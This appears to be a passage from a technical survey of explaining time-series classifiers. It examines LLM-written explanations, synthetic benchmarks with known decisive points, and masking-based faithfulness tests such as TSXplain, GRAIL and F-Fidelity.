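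With three prototypes per class, a feature can also separate the prototypes by coincidence. A feature that is unrelated to the classes and appears in half of all series has a 2 in 64 chance, or about 3 per cent, of separating six prototypes perfectly. A curve has dozens of features that someone could describe, so one or two may fit by accident, and checking the rules against the same six curves will not reveal this.

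The rules also changed from run to run. Martí-Pérez and colleagues scored how similar in meaning the repeated rule sets were, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.82 for one class of UMD, an easier data set, but only 0.49 and 0.52 for the two classes of ECG200. The classifier had not changed between runs, so the differences came from rule generation. The study also tested whether such rules help people predict the classifier's output.

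### Decision rules passed to ChatGPT

*Generate Explanations for Time-series classification by ChatGPT* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from numerical features. The software package TSFRESH calculates hundreds of features for each series, such as how often it crosses zero. A decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of threshold tests, selects the most useful features and produces rules. One rule assigns class 3 if a recording has fewer than 6 zero crossings and a fitted line has an intercept above 0.4.

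A lookup table then translates the rule into words: "If there are few direction changes and a big decreasing trend, then class 3." Xue and colleagues asked ChatGPT what each feature might mean physically and chose the wording by hand. "A big decreasing trend" looks like a wrong translation of the intercept, which is the height at which the fitted line starts, because a line can start high and still rise. The slope would show whether the trend is decreasing.

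The translation also discards detail. Recordings with 7 and 60 zero crossings are both described as having "a lot of" direction changes. ChatGPT receives only the translated rules and a similar description of the new recording, then chooses the class itself. In a published example, ChatGPT responded that a recording seemed to fit both "shake hand" and "move to left". It gave more weight to the direction changes and described a hand turning left and right while gradually dropping. This ambiguity can't arise in a decision tree, which assigns each recording to exactly one class.

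The resulting text therefore explains, at best, GPT-4's own choice rather than the tree's decision. This makes it a self-explanation, which raises separate problems. The two choices also sometimes differed. On recordings of people combing their hair, the tree was right every time and GPT-4 was right 92 per cent of the time.

| Input | What the language model learns about the classifier | What it learns about the signal |
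|---|---|---|
| Filtered attribution scores (Pourghasem) | The predicted class and the estimated influence of a few readings | Nothing beyond the names of channels and time steps |
| Labelled prototypes (Martí-Pérez and colleagues) | The class predicted for each prototype | The full shape of those curves |
| Translated feature rules (Xue and colleagues) | The rules of a decision tree, in approximate words | Whether a few features lie above or below a threshold |

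Only the attribution scores describe how the classifier treated the particular series, and they come without the readings. The prototypes show plenty of signal but not which part of it the classifier used. For the rules in the third row, a template that printed the tests the recording passed could have given the exact reason for the tree's decision. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, observes more broadly that explanations from language models use the vocabulary of the field but typically have no grounding in the variables and mechanisms inside the predictive model.

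### Newer models and richer prompts

Stronger language models should make fewer mistakes with numbers, but they can still fill gaps in the prompt from general knowledge. *TRACE-TS* (Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen 3.5-122B to describe the attributions of a classifier for human activities. It took scores from two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and made them all non-negative, which again removes the difference between evidence for and against a class. It then multiplied each reading's two scores and took the square root, which favours readings on which both methods agree. For example, a reading with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.3, whereas a plain average would be 0.5.

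A program then converts the top regions into short records, each with a channel name from a fixed list, a rough phase of the recording and a level of confidence. From these records, Qwen writes a chain of observations, inferences and a conclusion, with each claim linked to the claims that support it. The links make it easy to trace a conclusion back to an observation, but the observations themselves are less secure. For example, Qwen writes "periodic arm acceleration", although the records contain the location and strength of the evidence and no readings. Qwen would have to supply "periodic" from its knowledge of how arms move, an inference of the kind Pourghasem had to forbid. Rastogi and colleagues used the finished chains to train a smaller model that classifies and explains at the same time.

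Showing the language model the signal alongside the attribution avoids this gap. In *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs*, Vuong, Bui and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on pictures of heart traces. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the picture, the class probabilities and a heat map from Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which areas of an image supported a class. They also gave it a guide to reading heart traces, which other language models had compiled from medical textbooks.

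The guide raised the average similarity between the reports and the data set's written diagnoses from 0.82 to about 0.95. When a second language model judged pairs of reports, it preferred those written with the guide in 62 or 76 per cent of cases, depending on which model was the judge. Neither result measures faithfulness. Vuong and colleagues calculated the similarity from the diagnostic summary alone, leaving out the report's list of evidence.

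The diagnosis and the classifier's decision can also conflict. In one comparison, the classifier detected only 44 per cent of the heart attacks. If it missed one and Gemini recognised it from the picture, the report would score well even though it contradicted the decision it was supposed to explain. A textbook guide may add to the problem because it encourages Gemini to give a cardiologist's reasons. If the classifier relied on something irrelevant, as the neural network for the factory press did, the guide could make the classifier's decision sound medically sensible.

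*EEG-Xplain* (2026) describes a system for brain recordings in which a language model assesses whether an attribution makes physiological sense. If it does, the system treats this as supplementary evidence that the attribution is valid. But a classifier might have learned to rely on muscle noise, and then a correct attribution would look physiologically implausible, so an implausible attribution is as much a reason to investigate the classifier as the attribution itself.

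A better option may be to improve the scores before giving them to a language model. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides a heartbeat into the named waves that cardiologists use and scores features such as a wave's height or width. To estimate a feature's influence, it regenerates the wave with a different but realistic value for that feature and measures how the classifier's output changes. The method does not produce sentences, but a language model given these scores could attribute a decision to a tall wave with some justification, because the height itself was tested. *GRAIL* also reports how much of the output the named features fail to reproduce, and an explanation could include this figure.

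### Checking the text against the scores

Some recent work on tabular data, such as credit applications, automates the comparison that Pourghasem made by hand. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) lists the usual precautions in credit scoring: giving the language model only a few top-ranked factors, forbidding it to invent numbers, and always choosing the most likely next word. The Leiden pipeline took the first precaution and, in effect, the third.

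*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a correction loop. A language model extracts the rank, sign and value of each factor from the finished text, and the system compares them with the original table of SHAP scores. If the text has turned a negative influence into a positive one, the system sends the writing model a correction and has it rewrite the text. The same check would suit time series, with a channel and a time step in place of each factor. It must use the original scores, because if the prompt had already dropped a minus sign, comparing the text with the prompt would miss the error.

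*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) likewise scores value, sign and rank separately, partly because language models may reverse a sign that seems counterintuitive. Separate scores are more informative than a single rating out of 5 because a text can name the right reading but get the direction of its influence wrong. That error matters more to an operator than a misplaced rank.

A different check tests whether the language model uses the scores at all. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a study of how well chemicals dissolve, compared 30 pairs of explanations written from the same prompt template. In each pair, one explanation described a trained predictor and the other described a predictor with random internal settings. The paired explanations agreed very little, so the language model had not simply recited general chemistry. The study treats this as evidence of strict faithfulness, but that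 claim is too strong, because a language model that reversed the sign of every score would also produce different texts for the two predictors.

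## Tests on data where the decisive points are known

Researchers can rarely tell from real recordings whether an attribution is wrong, so they make artificial series in which only certain points depend on the class. They train a classifier until it makes almost no mistakes, compute an attribution for each test series, and check whether the highest scores fall on the points that depend on the class.

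*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a software package for such tests. The package builds each series as x = n + f, where n is a background, such as random noise, and f is a pattern that depends on the class, such as a pulse. The pattern is zero outside a chosen window. The package stores this window as a row of ones and zeros, which serves as the answer key.

### The Spike data

*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Spike data set, on which Pourghasem later developed the prompts for Llama. The data have three independently generated channels with a steady trend and spikes at random moments. In the original task, a network predicts a label at every time step. The correct label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in channel 0 and stays at 1.

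Pourghasem kept only the label at the last step, so each series has one class, and set aside 200 of the 1,000 series for testing. Each series has 240 readings, 80 per channel. A transformer, which can compare all time steps directly, classified 99.5 per cent of the test series correctly, and a recurrent network, which processes the steps in order, classified all of them correctly.

For a class 1 series, the answer key marks only one reading as decisive, the first spike in channel 0. This fits the original task better than the adapted one. If channel 0 has two spikes, either is enough for class 1, but the key includes only the first. An attribution that highlights the later spike could therefore be right about the classifier and still score lower.

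### AUROC and AUPRC

Two common measures compare an attribution with the key after ranking the readings by score. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen important reading ranks above a randomly chosen unimportant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends on which readings rank highest. If an explanation includes every reading ranked above some cut-off, precision is the share of included readings that are important, and recall is the share of important readings that are included. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall.

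If one reading in 240 matters and it comes r-th in the ranking, then r − 1 of the 239 unimportant readings outrank it:

AUROC = 1 − (r − 1) / 239 and AUPRC = 1 / r

| Rank of the important reading | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.962 | 0.100 |
| 24 | 0.904 | 0.042 |

If a spike ranks tenth among 240 readings, the AUROC is 0.962, which looks excellent, but an explanation that named the top three readings would miss the spike. The AUROC is high because the spike outranks 230 readings that no explanation would have mentioned anyway. AUPRC penalizes the nine wrong readings above the spike much more heavily. Random rankings of many such series would have an AUPRC of about 1/240, or 0.004. The figure is even lower for the Spike data because class 0 series contain no important readings.

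### Four attribution methods on the Spike data

Pourghasem tested Temporal Integrated Gradients and three methods that replace readings. Temporal Occlusion replaces the newest reading and measures how much the output changes. DynaMask learns a mask that assigns an importance value to each reading in the series. ExtremalMask does the same but also trains a network to supply realistic replacement values.

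| Method | Transformer: AUROC | Transformer: AUPRC | Recurrent network: AUROC | Recurrent network: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.996 | 0.963 | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Temporal Occlusion | 0.992 | 0.922 | 0.998 | 0.785 |
| DynaMask | 0.670 | 0.005 | 0.627 | 0.002 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.627 | 0.022 | 0.907 | 0.011 |

On the recurrent network, ExtremalMask's AUROC of 0.907 looks good, but its AUPRC is only 0.011, so a text based on its top scores would almost always name the wrong readings. DynaMask's AUPRC is close to what random ranking would give.

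Pourghasem suggests that DynaMask and ExtremalMask did badly because masking suits images, where the important regions are larger. That can't be the whole reason, since Temporal Occlusion also replaces readings and scored 0.922. The answer key may have helped the two better methods. Both measure what each new reading adds to the earlier ones, and once the first spike has determined the class, a later spike adds little. Both methods therefore favor the first spike, as the answer key does, but a mask learned over the whole series would not necessarily do so. This could explain part of the masking methods' shortfall, though probably not scores near zero.

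Temporal Integrated Gradients did worse on the recurrent network, even though that network was the more accurate classifier. Part of the drop may come from the fact that Pourghasem ranked the readings of many series together, so a large score in one series can outrank the spike in another. Suppose the spike in one series scores 12 and the next reading scores 5, while the spike in a second series scores only 4. Each spike ranks first in its own series, but in the joint ranking the reading that scores 5 comes ahead of the second spike, and the AUPRC is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) also reports the average rank of the important reading within its own series, which avoids this problem.

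Even a very high AUPRC doesn't guarantee a correct text, because AUPRC only measures how well the readings are ranked, and a text also depends on where the ranking is cut off. In Pourghasem's example series, the prompt for Llama listed the readings at step 43 in channels 0 and 1. If the channel 0 reading is the planted spike, as its high score suggests, a text that repeated the list would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5. Comparing the points named in the texts with the known decisive points would have tested the texts themselves.

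### Harder patterns

The Spike task is deliberately easy, and good results on it do not carry over to harder ones. Tonekaboni and colleagues also made "State" data, in which a hidden state determines which of two channels controls the label, and the answer key marks the relevant channel at the moment the state changes. Integrated Gradients had an AUPRC of 0.671 on their version of the Spike data and 0.041 on the State data. The method that did best on the Spike data replaces readings with values drawn from the same channel, and its score fell from 0.932 to 0.025. Their own method, FIT, fell from 0.866 to 0.171. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* made a small change to the Spike task, delaying the change of label until two steps after the spike, and FIT and two other methods became significantly less accurate. All these networks predicted a label at every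 step, not one class for a whole series.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known early warning about whole-series classification in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, where they found that attribution methods in many cases did about as well as a random ranking. They tested ten methods and four kinds of network on 70 artificial data sets, most of them with 50 channels and 50 time steps. In the basic design, they raised a block of readings by a constant for one class and lowered it for the other. They reported results only for networks that were more than 95 per cent accurate. The kind of network affected the results more than the attribution method did.

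The methods usually found the right time steps but then gave high scores to nearly every channel at those steps. In the machine example, such an attribution would justify "something happened at step 31" but not "temperature peaked at step 31". Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the time steps first, then scoring the channels only where a time step seems important, and multiplying the two scores. For plain gradients on a convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on one data set and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. (They weighted precision and recall by the size of the scores, so these figures are not comparable with the ones for the Spike data.)

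Later benchmarks have not shown any one attribution method to be clearly best. Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023), in *XTSC-Bench*, built 60 single-channel and 60 multi-channel data sets on the same pattern. Attributions matched the planted region less well when there were several channels. On single-channel data, the two-step scoring of Ismail's group increased the share of the total score inside the planted region for plain gradients but reduced it for a version of SHAP. No specialised method consistently beat the plain ones. Changing how a network is trained may help as much as changing the attribution method. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) tested a new training procedure on the 2020 benchmark and got the best results from a convolutional network paired with Integrated Gradients.

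The accuracy of attributions can also differ between the classes of a single data set. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, hid a pattern at a random place in 150 steps of noise. The pattern had the same basic shape in both classes and differed only in height or length. In seven of eight data sets, the attributions located it better in the class where it was taller or longer. For one network and pulses of different lengths, Integrated Gradients scored 0.248 on the short pulse and 0.711 on the long one, on a version of AUPRC where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. An operator therefore has good reason to trust the explanations for one class more than those for the other, but an average over both classes would hide this difference.

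New methods are still tested this way. *TimeSliver* (2026) compares AUPRC on four artificial data sets. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) explains a classifier through a learned dictionary of recurring patterns and reports better results than the competing methods on two artificial data sets. On one of them, its AUPRC was 0.741, averaged over ten runs. The same value and spread appear for an electricity-demand forecasting data set, so one of the two may be a copying error. If 0.741 is correct, the leading method still often ranks other readings above the planted ones.

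### A classifier whose inputs can be listed

Another way to know the answer is to use a classifier simple enough to read. Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, did this with three sets of monitoring data from supercomputers and one set of recorded hand signals. They summarised each channel by 11 statistics, such as its mean and its highest percentiles, and trained a logistic regression:

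y = S(w · x)

Here x contains the statistics, w contains one weight for each, and S converts the weighted sum into a probability. A penalty during training pushes most weights to exactly zero. Ates and colleagues strengthened the penalty until the classifier used fewer than ten channels. It used 5 of the 819 channels in Cori, a data set for recognising which program a supercomputer is running. A channel whose weights are all zero cannot affect the output, so any explanation that gives it as a reason for the decision is wrong.

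SHAP had perfect precision on all four data sets: its explanations included only channels the classifier used. LIME had low precision on Cori and on Taxonomist, another data set for recognising programs. Ates and colleagues suggest that LIME's random sampling may be responsible. LIME fits a linear equation to the sampled outputs. With 819 channels and 11 statistics for each, there are 9,009 candidate features, and some that the classifier doesn't use may fit the outputs by coincidence.

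Their own method also had perfect precision, but its design makes this almost inevitable. It replaces whole channels with those of a training series from another class until the predicted class changes. Replacing a channel that the classifier doesn't use has no effect on the prediction, so the search is unlikely to select it. Every method had recall below 1, which is not necessarily a fault, because a particular decision may depend on only some of the channels that the classifier uses in general.

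This test has the advantage of taking the correct answer from the classifier rather than from assumptions about the data, and it also works on real recordings. But it checks only which channels an explanation names, not which time steps, and success on a weighted sum is weak evidence that a method will work on a neural network. LIME's failure is more informative because it shows that a popular method can name irrelevant sensors even when the classifier is very simple.

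### When the key and the classifier disagree

A planted pattern determines the class in the data, but a network may recognise the class by something else. Baer warns that generating the data can accidentally introduce such shortcuts. One could arise when a program rescales every series to a standard deviation of 1, a common preparation step. In a series of 80 readings, a spike of height 20 on top of noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the overall standard deviation to about 2.4, so rescaling shrinks the noise to about 0.41 of its original size. A classifier could reach perfect accuracy by detecting the reduced noise instead of the spike. A correct attribution would then highlight the background and fail the test.

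A network may also need only part of the pattern. On one of the data sets with a raised level, the attributions for the class with the longer pattern scored little better than chance. Baer and colleagues suggest that the attributions concentrate on the points where the level changes, while the key covers the whole raised stretch. If the network relies on those points, the sentence "the level rose at step 40" would explain the decision well but score poorly. High accuracy is therefore only limited evidence that a classifier relies on the points in the key. In the Spike data, it is strong evidence that the classifier uses channel 0, since the other channels contain no information about the class, but weaker evidence about the exact time step, because a network might respond to the fall just after the spike.

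Real sensor data seldom comes with the decisive points marked, and experts can supply only a substitute. For heartbeat recordings, Oublal and colleagues treat the QRS interval, the sharp central part of each beat, as the correct answer. A cardiologist would look there for the disorders in question, but a network might have learned to use another part of the trace. An attribution that correctly identified that other part would score badly, just as an accurate explanation of the factory press classifier would have contradicted the engineers.

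The phone recordings have no key of either kind, so Pourghasem chose Temporal Integrated Gradients to explain them because of its results on the Spike data. But the phone recordings contain continuous movement, not isolated spikes. The thesis also explained a recurrent network on them, because it was slightly more accurate than the transformer. The closest known result for this method with a recurrent network is therefore an AUPRC of 0.791, not the 0.963 that led Pourghasem to choose the method.

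## Tests that remove the points the text names

Masking the points that an explanation names doesn't require knowing the correct explanation, so anyone who can run the classifier can do it, even for a single real recording. The result is harder to interpret than it looks, because masking a point means replacing its value with another one.

### The flip check in TSXplain

TSXplain, the template system of Munir and colleagues, tests each explanation by replacing the points it names with a straight line between the readings on either side and running the network again. After the text, it prints a confidence rating, which is high if the predicted class changes and low if it stays the same.

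In the five-step temperature example, the line replaces the 6 at step 31 with a 1, matching the readings around it. The result depends only on whether the predicted class changes, not on how far the probability falls. With a cut-off of 0.5, a fall from 0.94 to 0.51 would mean low confidence, but a fall from 0.52 to 0.49 would mean high confidence.

Munir and colleagues ran the check on their synthetic machine data, whose test set contains 1,696 anomalous series. They counted only the 1,511 that the network had classified correctly.

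| Masked steps | Class flips (high confidence) | Class stays (low confidence) | Share that flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named step | 1,104 | 407 | 73% |
| The named step and its two neighbours | 1,319 | 192 | 87% |

At least 215 explanations, or 14 per cent, therefore change label when the mask is widened, although the sentences and the network stay the same. That is more than half of the 407 that get low confidence with the narrow mask. The number could be as high as 599 if the wider mask also undid some flips, but such reversals are probably rare.

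The wider mask is meant to allow for a highlighted point that is slightly off, but it can also give high confidence to a text that names the wrong step. Suppose the text named step 32, where the temperature was an ordinary 1. The narrow mask would replace that reading with 3.5, halfway between its neighbours, and leave the peak at step 31 untouched. The class would probably stay the same, and the explanation would rightly get low confidence. The wider mask would also cover step 31, remove the peak and flip the class, so the same explanation would get high confidence.

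The published rates also leave out false alarms, which are normal series that the network wrongly classified as anomalous. TSXplain explains these too, and an operator may most need a reliable explanation when the alarm is wrong.

### Necessary and sufficient points

The flip check can give low confidence to an explanation that names a point the network did use. Suppose temperature peaks at step 31, torque peaks at step 12, and either peak is enough for an alarm. Masking one peak leaves the other in place, so the class doesn't change. Someone who tested the two peaks separately would conclude that neither mattered.

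The opposite error occurs when a classification requires two conditions at once. If the network raises the alarm only when temperature peaks and torque dips, masking the temperature peak is enough to flip the class. A text that names only temperature then gets high confidence, although it omits the torque dip.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, separate the two properties involved. Points are necessary if replacing them changes the predicted class. They are sufficient if the class stays the same when everything else is replaced. Because the filler is random, Ma and colleagues define both properties as probabilities:

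Necessity = P(masking the points changes the class | keeping only them preserves it)

Sufficiency = P(keeping only the points preserves the class | masking them changes it)

A third probability, that both things happen, describes points that are necessary and sufficient together. The invented cases work out as follows.

| What raises the alarm | Points the text names | Does masking them change the class? | Does keeping only them preserve it? |
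|---|---|---|---|
| Either peak | Temperature | no | yes |
| Either peak | Temperature and torque | yes | yes |
| Temperature peak with torque dip | Temperature | yes | no |
| Temperature peak with torque dip | Temperature and torque | yes | yes |

The flip check covers only the third column. Running both tests would show that the texts in the first and third rows are incomplete. Ma and colleagues argue that most existing methods for time series have the opposite gap, because they search for points that preserve the prediction but never check whether those points are necessary for it.

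Ma and colleagues illustrate the distinction between necessary and sufficient points with a heart attack that raises one segment of the trace in some leads and lowers it in others. Either change alone preserves the classifier's prediction, but masking the raised segment flips it, while masking the lowered one does not. The flip can happen only if the rest of the real trace counts against a heart attack more than the filler does, an assumption they don't state. Otherwise the lowered segment, which is sufficient by itself, would still be sufficient after someone masks only the raised one. The distinction between necessary and sufficient points therefore depends on the filler.

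### When the filler changes the class

Masking can make a series off-distribution, and the classifier's output then means little. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw of masking-based methods. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) measured how much masking can reduce accuracy when no explanation guides it. They masked randomly chosen values in boiler recordings (20 sensors, 36 time steps) and recorded how often two networks still recognised the correct class.

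| Network | No masking | 5% masked | 10% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 80.1% | 67.8% | 61.5% |
| Convolutional network | 82.2% | 68.9% | 57.9% |

Masking a random 5 per cent of the values lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 percentage points. Some of that loss may reflect missing information, but 95 per cent of the values remained. When Zheng and colleagues masked 10 per cent of the words in film reviews, a recurrent network's accuracy fell by less than 3 points. If removing the points an explanation names changes the prediction, that is therefore weaker evidence for the explanation when the model is a fragile time-series classifier than when it is a text classifier.

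Some tests of explanations still use crude filler. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) sets the top 15 per cent of the inputs to zero and interprets a larger loss of performance as a sign of better attribution. On an epilepsy data set, this lowered its classifier's AUROC, a measure of how well it separates the classes, by 63.5 per cent. AUROC can't exceed 1, so it must have fallen to 0.365 or lower, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Losing information should only reduce a classifier to guessing, so the masking must have pushed it towards the wrong class. The zeros may have resembled evidence for that class, or the remaining points may have favoured it.

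A filler can also resemble one class more than another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, describe a classifier that has learned to associate zeros with one class. Masking with zeros would then reinforce that class even if the attribution had found the right points. They tested two kinds of network on four public data sets and found that masking often worked as a test for some classes but not others. The fillers that worked best overall often had the largest differences between classes. They also cite an earlier benchmark of 16 masking methods, in which no more than 60 per cent of the series changed class on most data sets.

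TSXplain's straight line favours "normal" in this way. In the machine data, a series is anomalous if it contains an outlying reading. Replacing that reading with a straight line produces a normal series, so the class should flip whatever the explanation says about the reading. The flip is still reasonable evidence about the location, since the network evidently responded to something there.

The same filler would fail on other kinds of anomaly. If a sensor got stuck and recorded a constant value for ten steps, a straight line across those steps would reproduce the fault, so the network would receive the same input as before and a correct explanation would get low confidence.

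### The missing controls

A flip rate of 73 per cent is hard to judge without a control, and the obvious one is to mask the same number of randomly chosen points in each series. If random masking flipped the classifier's decision for 60 per cent of the series, the explanations would have added little. For the machine data, the random rate would probably be much lower, because each series has 150 readings and a single random choice would hit a lone outlier less than 1 per cent of the time.

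A harder control would mask the most extreme reading in each series, chosen without using the network. Because the anomalies are outliers, this might flip nearly as many series as masking the point with the highest gradient. If it did, the flip rate would show that the network responds to outliers, but not that TSXplain's gradients are needed to find them. Munir and colleagues report neither comparison.

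They also don't report what happens when only the named points remain, and their method of filling gaps with straight lines would not suit that test. Suppose the test kept only the first temperature reading, the last one and the peak at step 31. The lines between them would form a long ramp up to 6 and back down, with a value of about 5.8 at step 30, so the peak would no longer be sharp. Ma and colleagues instead draw each missing value at random, using the mean and variance of the training data at that step and channel. This avoids the ramp, but independent draws can produce a jagged series that no real sensor would record.

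Munir and colleagues concede that their experiment "does not strongly imply causality", although in their conclusion they describe the check as assessing whether a point is "indeed causal". The check is an experiment on the network, so a flip shows that changing the input caused the output to change. But the change both removes the old value and introduces a new one, and the flip alone can't separate the effects of the two.

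Some other tests do include controls. Baer and colleagues use a measure that masks the points twice, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. After each step i, it compares the probabilities q<sub>i</sub> that the classifier still gives to the original class:

Degradation score = (1/m) Σ (q<sub>i</sub><sup>least first</sup> − q<sub>i</sub><sup>most first</sup>)

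If the probabilities after one, two and three masked points are 0.93, 0.92 and 0.90 in one order and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20 in the other, the score is 0.55, the difference between the two averages. Taking the difference cancels the effect of a filler that damages every series equally, but not the effect of one that favours one class. Baer and colleagues therefore average the scores of two classes and subtract a penalty of half the difference between them. An attribution method that scores 1 for one class and 0 for the other averages 0.5 but has a penalised score of 0.

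*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) also masks in random and reversed order and varies the filler. Its classifier represents each stretch of a series as a list of weights over learned concepts. One filler sets all the weights to zero, another makes them equal, and a third uses their average at that position in the training data. If an attribution beats the random order only with the zero filler, the advantage may come from the filler.

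An explanation method can beat random order on average and still be unreliable for individual series. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), a study of forecasting rather than classification, masked the inputs to 30 series in order of importance. The forecasts deteriorated far faster than with random order, a statistically significant difference. But the standard deviation of this advantage across series was about as large as its mean. If the advantages followed a bell curve, roughly one series in six would have had none.

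### Realistic filler in GRAIL

GRAIL, a method by Menadjiev and colleagues, scores features of named regions such as a heartbeat's QRS complex. When GRAIL removes a region, it fills the gap with a generated one that looks real.

GRAIL treats these features as players in a cooperative game, a mathematical model for dividing a joint result among the contributors. For any set of features S, the method keeps the features in S at their real values. It gives every other feature a value drawn from a reference group, which by default consists of normal cases. A generator then draws a new region with those features and joins it to the signal on either side. The value of the set is the average output over many such draws:

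v(S) = E[f(x′(S))]

Here x′(S) is the regenerated signal and f is the classifier's output on a log-odds scale. To find what a feature contributes, GRAIL restores the features one at a time, records how much the output changes when that feature returns, and averages the change over many orders to get the feature's score. In every order, the features of one region stay next to each other, so their scores, called Owen values, add up to a score for the region.

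This averaging handles the two sufficient peaks better than the flip check, which would miss both if it tested them separately. Suppose either peak alone raises the output by 4 and restoring the other adds nothing. Whichever peak is restored first gets a contribution of 4, and the other gets 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each averages 2.

Menadjiev and colleagues tested the scores by removing each region in turn and comparing the change in the output with the region's score. They report the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the rankings agree and −1 if one reverses the other. They calculated it once with GRAIL's generator as the filler and once with a cruder replacement. The table compares GRAIL with the static version of WindowSHAP, which computes SHAP scores for fixed windows and uses an unrealistic filler.

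| Data | Series tested | GRAIL, realistic filler | GRAIL, crude filler | WindowSHAP, realistic filler | WindowSHAP, crude filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30 | 0.872 | −0.184 | −0.298 | 0.548 |
| Heartbeats | 100 | 0.828 | 0.374 | 0.625 | 0.506 |
| Engine sensor | 24 | 0.864 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.386 |
| Semiconductor sensor | 24 | 0.542 | −0.079 | 0.020 | 0.157 |

Each method does better than the other when the test uses that method's own kind of filler. On the synthetic data, GRAIL looks excellent with one filler and worse than random with the other, even though its scores are the same in both tests. The same is true of WindowSHAP, with the fillers reversed. Anyone who published only one of the two tests could therefore choose which method appeared better.

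Realistic filler is better in principle, but the figure of 0.872 has two problems. GRAIL uses the same generator to calculate its scores and to test them, which gives it an advantage. The generator also fits the synthetic data worst, because it draws smooth curves and the background there is independent noise, and this is the data set where the choice of filler makes the most difference. The heartbeat data give more convincing evidence, because the generator imitates heartbeats better and both methods have clearly positive correlations with both fillers.

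The result of 0.872 also comes from only 30 series. In two later comparisons on the synthetic data, apparently with the same default settings, GRAIL scored 0.620 and 0.662 with realistic filler. One of these comparisons also covered heartbeats, where GRAIL scored 0.694 instead of 0.828. Menadjiev and colleagues don't explain the differences. They also replaced the standard generator with a neural network that had learned to generate regions. With realistic filler, the synthetic result fell only from 0.662 to 0.610, but with crude filler it rose from −0.092 to 0.335. Two generators that both aim for realism can therefore lead to different judgements.

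Work on forecasting supports the same caution. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) examined FIT, which Tonekaboni and colleagues tested on the Spike data, and similar methods that generate replacement values. It describes them as the right kind of approach but only partially reliable, because they tend to miss real influences.

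Realism also adds computing time. GRAIL takes around 12 seconds to explain one heartbeat, while the flip check needs only one more run of the network.

### Retraining the classifier

Another solution is to change the classifier so that masked series are no longer unfamiliar. The best-known test of this kind is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes an attribution for every training series, masks the highest-scoring points and trains a new network on the masked data. If the new network does badly, the masked points must have contained useful information.

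However, the mask itself can reveal the class. Suppose an attribution method always highlights early steps in normal series and late steps in anomalous ones. After masking, the gaps come early in one class and late in the other, and the new network can classify the series by where the gaps are. Its accuracy stays high, so the removed points look unimportant even if they were decisive. Zheng and colleagues cite this information leak as a reason to distrust ROAR.

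A test that keeps only the important points can leak the class in the same way, but here the leak makes an explanation look more faithful instead of less. *AnchorMoE* (2026) trains a separate network on the 20 per cent of time steps with the highest scores and treats higher accuracy as evidence of faithfulness. If the method kept early steps for one class and late steps for the other, the network could classify every series correctly from the positions of those steps, even if their readings were pure noise.

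Retraining also does not show whether the original network relied on the removed points. In the example with two sufficient peaks, a network trained without the temperature peaks would learn to use the torque peaks and might be just as accurate. That would show only that the data contain a second clue.

F-Fidelity, the method of Zheng and colleagues, avoids the leak by training with random masks. It trains a copy of the original network a little further on series in which up to 10 per cent of the values are missing at random. These masks don't depend on any explanation, so their position gives no information about the class. To test an explanation, F-Fidelity masks a random half of the important points, but never more than 10 per cent of the series. It repeats this 50 times and averages the loss of accuracy. It can also mask the unimportant points, and the loss should then be small if the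 explanation is good.

By default, F-Fidelity masks half of the readings an attribution marks as important at a time, up to a limit of 15 for the machine's 150 readings. If an attribution marks 40 readings, F-Fidelity masks 15 at a time instead of 20. But if a text names only step 31, half of one point rounds down to zero, so it masks nothing. Someone could change the setting to mask all the named points, but the method is designed for comparing attribution methods, not for checking a short sentence.

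Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding more and more noise to attributions from Integrated Gradients. A good test should rank the noisier versions lower. They scored the rankings from −1 (perfect) to 1 (completely reversed). For a convolutional network classifying recordings of human movement, plain masking scored 0.78, so it mostly ranked the noisier attributions higher. ROAR scored −0.90 and F-Fidelity −1.00. A simpler test that masks random subsets but leaves the network unchanged also scored −1.00, so most of the improvement in this case came from masking fewer points at once. With a recurrent network, all four tests ranked the attributions perfectly.

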